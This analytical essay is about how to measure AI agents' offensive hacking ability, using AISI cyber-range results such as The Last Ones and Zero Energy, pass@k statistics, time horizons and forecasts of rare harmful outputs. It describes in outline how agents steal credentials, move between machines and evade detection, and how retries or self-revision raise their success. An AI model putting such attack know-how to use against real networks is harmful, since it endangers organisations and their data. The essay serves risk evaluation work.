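The 30% is the agent's success rate on a single try. The 83% is its chance of at least one success in five tries, which researchers call pass@5 (or pass@k for *k* tries). The 0.2% is its chance of succeeding all five times. The table gives the same scores for two better agents, assuming tries are independent.

| Success on one try | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
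|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

The company with the invoices would much prefer the 90% agent to the 60% one, because it gets five in a row right 59% of the time instead of 8%. The choice would matter little to a thief who needs only one success in five tries and loses nothing by failing, because even the 60% agent would succeed at least once about 99% of the time.

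Which score fits an attack depends largely on what happens after a failure. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) call a target "stateful" if earlier attempts permanently change it, as when a login page locks an account after several wrong passwords. They assume the attacker gets one chance at such a target, so the score for a single try applies. Pass@k suits targets that the attacker can reset or that exist in many copies. An attacker who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords, for example, can keep trying to crack them for as long as they like. Pass@k also suits a criminal who attacks many similar companies and needs only one to pay.

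The all-*k* score suits fewer kinds of attack. A saboteur who has to shut down five power stations at once to cause a blackout must succeed at all five. A spy who returns to the same network every week must also succeed every time, by staying unnoticed on each visit.

Pass@k can also measure the risk of harm that nobody told the agent to cause. If a company runs its own agent 10,000 times, it can count a harmful act as a "success" and estimate the chance that at least one run includes such an act.

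A high pass@k helps an attacker only if they can tell which try worked. Wei and colleagues argue that hackers usually can, because they either gain access or do not. An attacker can test a password or a software flaw this way, but not an agent's opinion on which stolen documents are valuable.

Publishing all three scores also shows whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task succeeds at least once in five tries 97% of the time and in all five 3% of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both scores are 50%. Such measures are easy to miscalculate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) corrected its calculation of "outcome consistency" after readers found a mistake in an earlier version.

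### Which time horizon matters to an attacker

METR estimates two time horizons for agents on software tasks. The 50% horizon is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is shorter. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* focuses on the 80% horizon for hacking. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the tasks in AISI's collection.

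An attacker who can try again hardly needs 80% reliability. Seven independent tries at a 10% success rate give about a 52% chance of at least one success. Even the 50% horizon is therefore too strict for a patient criminal with many targets, and a 10% horizon would be more informative.

However, a long attack contains many tasks, and an alert defender may allow only one try at each. If an attack has ten stages, each as long as the agent's 80% horizon, the agent has an 11% chance of completing the attack. If each stage is as long as its 50% horizon, the chance is 0.1%. An attacker who wants to leave an agent unsupervised for a day also needs to know that it will usually finish.

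The choice of success rate makes less difference to the trend. In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons for hacking were doubling every eight months at both 50% and 80%. METR found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. AISI calculates from METR's results that the 80% horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. If that rate continued, the 80% horizon would grow four- to sixfold in about eight to eleven months, so a government that waited for it to reach a certain length would act less than a year later than one that watched the 50% horizon.

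Neither level fits every attack, so a tester who has enough data should publish the success rate at each task length. AISI no longer has enough data to do this for the best models it tests. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. These results show that both models have long horizons, but not at what task length they begin to fail.

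Experts were also timed on only a little over a third of the tasks, and AISI relied on estimates for the others. When measuring success rates, it limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results from different years would be comparable. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

### A 32-step attack on a company network

Each of AISI's hacking tasks tests a few skills in isolation. *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, notes that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or repair their own errors. These failures suggest that single-task tests overestimate the risk, since a model that cannot combine its skills is less dangerous than its scores on separate tasks imply. Irregular, however, concludes that such tests underestimate the risk.

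AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones", to test agents on whole attacks. The agent starts inside the network without any passwords. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), it has to steal sensitive data from a protected database, an attack with 32 steps that include finding weaknesses, stealing credentials, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar programs work. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

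AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten runs. It completed an average of 22 steps per run, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed the attack in six of ten runs.

The 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For three successes in ten, it runs from about 7% to 65%, and for six in ten, from about 26% to 88%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of at least three successes between them would appear about 26% of the time, so their scores on The Last Ones are only weak evidence that the newer version is better. It probably is better, though, because it also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower",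 that the older one could not.

Estimating pass@k from so few runs adds to the uncertainty. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the usual estimate, which Wei and colleagues also use, is:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten April runs, and 21 of them contain no success, so the estimated pass@5 is 92%. The simpler formula gave 83% for a 30% success rate, but it tends to underestimate when the rate comes from a small sample. However, the interval of 7% to 65% for one try becomes 29% to over 99% for five, so an attacker with five tries might fail most of the time or almost never.

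### The cost of a half-finished attack

Mythos Preview finished roughly 220 steps in April, 96 of them in its three complete runs, so its seven failed runs must have averaged about 18 steps. That is only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Mythos Preview's lead came mainly from the runs in which it got through the later steps.

An agent that stops at step 16 or 18 could still have done a lot of damage in a real company. AISI groups the steps into nine milestones, which The Decoder describes as running from reconnaissance to full takeover of the network. By the middle, an agent has probably stolen passwords and taken control of some machines, though the average does not show which. Even if the database was safe, the company would have to find out what the intruder had reached, replace the passwords and rebuild the machines.

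An unfinished attack can also make the next one easier. In tests described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model used the progress another model had made on the same system, which saved time and money. A real company that repaired only part of the damage could face the same problem.

The average number of steps completed is a poor measure of the harm from partial attacks. Ten runs that all stop at step 16 have the same average as five that stop at the beginning and five that steal the database. The average also counts every step equally, although copying a customer database harms the company far more than listing its machines. Risk modellers could account for partial attacks if testers published where each run stopped and estimated the harm done by then.

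The range was also easier to attack than many real networks because it had no active defenders, few defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network.

### A harder network

In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range has three separate networks of accounts, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on each machine. The agent had to gain administrative control of the research network, and AISI had not planted a route for it to find.

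Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

| Model | Range | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
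| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The Astra models' lowest plausible success rates are above the April version's highest, even though the Astra models were tested on a more difficult network. The best agents are no longer unreliable on tests of this kind. They may still be unreliable in other conditions, and the samples are too small to rule out occasional failures. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would complete all 12 runs about 7% of the time.

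The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". More computing power or a human assistant could improve an agent's performance on this network, but the results are not a floor for attacks on real companies, because some of the test conditions favoured the agent. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, and a set-up mistake let the agents reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start.

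AI models may be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp increase in overall hacking ability, but GPT-6 Astra scored 52% for evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. On Zero Energy, where detection did not matter, one of these models always succeeded and the other always failed. The difference between them could be much smaller against an alert security team.

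Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, also warns against treating the results as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But many organisations have no such team. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves.

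### What a test with no successes proves

A model that never succeeds in a test may still succeed in use. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy 12 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, because an agent with that rate would do the same about 5% of the time.

More runs narrow the range of plausible success rates slowly. If an agent fails all 100 runs of a test, its true success rate could still be about 3%, since an agent with that rate would fail all 100 about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who used the agent 10,000 times would succeed about 300 times. Statisticians use the simple rule that after *n* failures and no successes, the highest plausible success rate is about 3/*n*.

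By this rule, a tester would need about 30,000 failures in a row to show that the agent's success rate is below one in 10,000. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $2.5 million. The result would also apply only to the network in the test.

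In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn more from failures. They studied harmful answers from chatbots rather than attacks by agents. A prompt that fails once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They calculated this chance for each prompt from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of a particular answer.

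They then looked at how the most dangerous prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer rises with the number of prompts. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts produces the harmful answer once in 100 million tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. Using ten times as many prompts has halved the number of zeros in the odds, from eight to four. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts will produce the harmful answer once in 100 tries, and the most dangerous of 100,000 once in ten. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no harmful answer.

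If *Q*(*n*) is the chance that the most dangerous of *n* prompts produces a harmful output, −log *Q*(*n*) falls as a power of *n*. Jones and colleagues fitted this curve to the ten most dangerous prompts in a small test and compared its predictions with results for up to 90,000 prompts.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some of the misses must have been very large, because the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A forecast that is too low may lead a company to release a dangerous model.

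The method would be difficult to apply to agents that attack computer networks. A tester can calculate the probability of a fixed answer in one step, but an agent's success depends on how the network responds to hundreds of commands. The forecasts also assume that real users draw their prompts from the same pool as the testers and don't adapt after failures, whereas attackers do adapt.

Partial progress gives some of the same information, since a run that stops at step 31 suggests a higher chance of success than one that stops at step 2. But it can also mislead. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. Anyone extrapolating from those steps would have expected it to keep matching Opus.

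### What a bigger budget buys

A test measures an agent with a particular budget and set of tools, and an attacker can change both. Wei and colleagues examined how much a small amount of extra computing power would improve an agent. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a 2024 open-weight model, on 36 hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The agent solved 58% of the puzzles in one try, with up to 20 rounds of commands.

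Eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor cost less than $36 and raised the agent's score by more than 40%, to at least 81%. Wei and colleagues compared five kinds of change, including extra tries, longer runs and further training on the agent's own successes. The most effective was letting the model revise its instructions after each failure, without help from a person or a stronger model.

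This gain depends partly on the choice of score. For targets that allow repeated attempts, Wei and colleagues compared a score over several tries with a baseline from a single try, so some of the improvement comes from having more chances. The gains were smaller for targets that allow only one attempt, where the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand.

A training experiment shows why a single score is not enough. Moderate training on 33 of a model's own successful runs improved its results on new puzzles. With twice as much training, the model did even better on a single try at the practice puzzles, but its attempts became more alike and its score over many tries fell. A tester who looked only at single tries would therefore have preferred the model with more training, even though the model with less training would have been more useful to an attacker with many tries.

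Wei and colleagues recommend that testers keep increasing the number of tries and the length of runs until the score stops rising. AISI has not reached that point on The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per run. The success rates measured for these models therefore partly reflect how much AISI was prepared to spend.

The cost of a run also varies widely between models. AISI puts a full-length run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Opus 4.5, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. But DeepSeek's model made less progress than the other two, and 70 runs would not complete the attack if they all stopped at the same step.

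On the shorter tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. This comparison favors the cheaper model because AISI left out every task that model sometimes failed. It is still fair for an attacker whose targets are all as easy as these tasks.

### What an evaluation should report

Recall should account for what the files are worth. Suppose a server holds one file worth $50,000 to an extortionist and nine worth $1,000 each. An agent that finds only the $50,000 file has a recall of 10% but has found 85% of the value, far more than an agent that finds the other nine and has a recall of 90%. The tester should also say whose losses or gains the values represent, since a factory's settings file may be worthless to a thief but essential to the factory.

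Testers also need to compare agents with people. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), researchers had human professionals and AI agents look for weaknesses in the same organisation's live network. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, compared well with the professionals at a fraction of the cost. However, the sample was too small for statistical tests, and the professionals worked for at most ten hours, while most such jobs last one or two weeks. The organisation's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally block, so the comparison does not show whether people or agents are better at avoiding detection.

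A comparison of this kind should count false reports as well as real weaknesses. An agent that reports 20 weaknesses, ten of them real, has found more than a person who reports eight real ones and nothing else. But someone has to investigate the agent's ten false reports, and that may take more effort than the two extra findings are worth.

The table applies these and the other measures to AISI's published summary of the April test of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones.

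| Measure | What to report | The April test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall weighted by value | Share of the files' total value that the agent finds | Not tested, as the agent had one set target |
| Precision | Share of the agent's claimed finds and successes that are real | Not given |
| Partial progress | Where each run stopped, and the harm by then | Average of 22 of 32 steps, with the range across runs; no estimate of harm |
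| Cost per success | Cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes | Limit of 100 million tokens per run; no cost in dollars |
| Repeated runs | Number of runs and successes, with an interval | Three of ten; no interval for the success rate |
| Recovery after errors | Share of errors that the agent notices and repairs | Not given |
| Active defenders | Success against people or programs that respond | No defenders and no penalty for alerts |
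| Comparison | Results for people and conventional tools on the same test | Estimate of 20 hours for a human expert; no conventional tools |

AISI's summary is strongest on partial progress and repeated runs. For Zero Energy, AISI also reported the median cost of a success, which was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. The Jakarta Post gives just over five hours, presumably for the fastest run, so a report should specify whether a time is for a typical run or the fastest one.

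The lack of data on recovery makes the failed runs hard to interpret. AISI says the number of steps an agent completes on its ranges before stalling does not show whether the agent lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not keep a long operation going. A tester could find out by completing the failed step for the agent and letting it continue. If the agent then made good progress, an attacker could get past the obstacle with one better tool or a few minutes of expert help.

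A test without active defenders cannot show what share of the agent's errors would have ended the attack. Two agents that both complete six runs in ten might perform very differently on a defended network if one sets off three alerts per run and the other sets off 300. A tester can count those alerts even before building a range with live defenders.

Uplift is hard to estimate because there is no comparison with conventional tools. An ordinary scanning program might complete some of the early reconnaissance steps, in which case Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps would overstate what AI adds.
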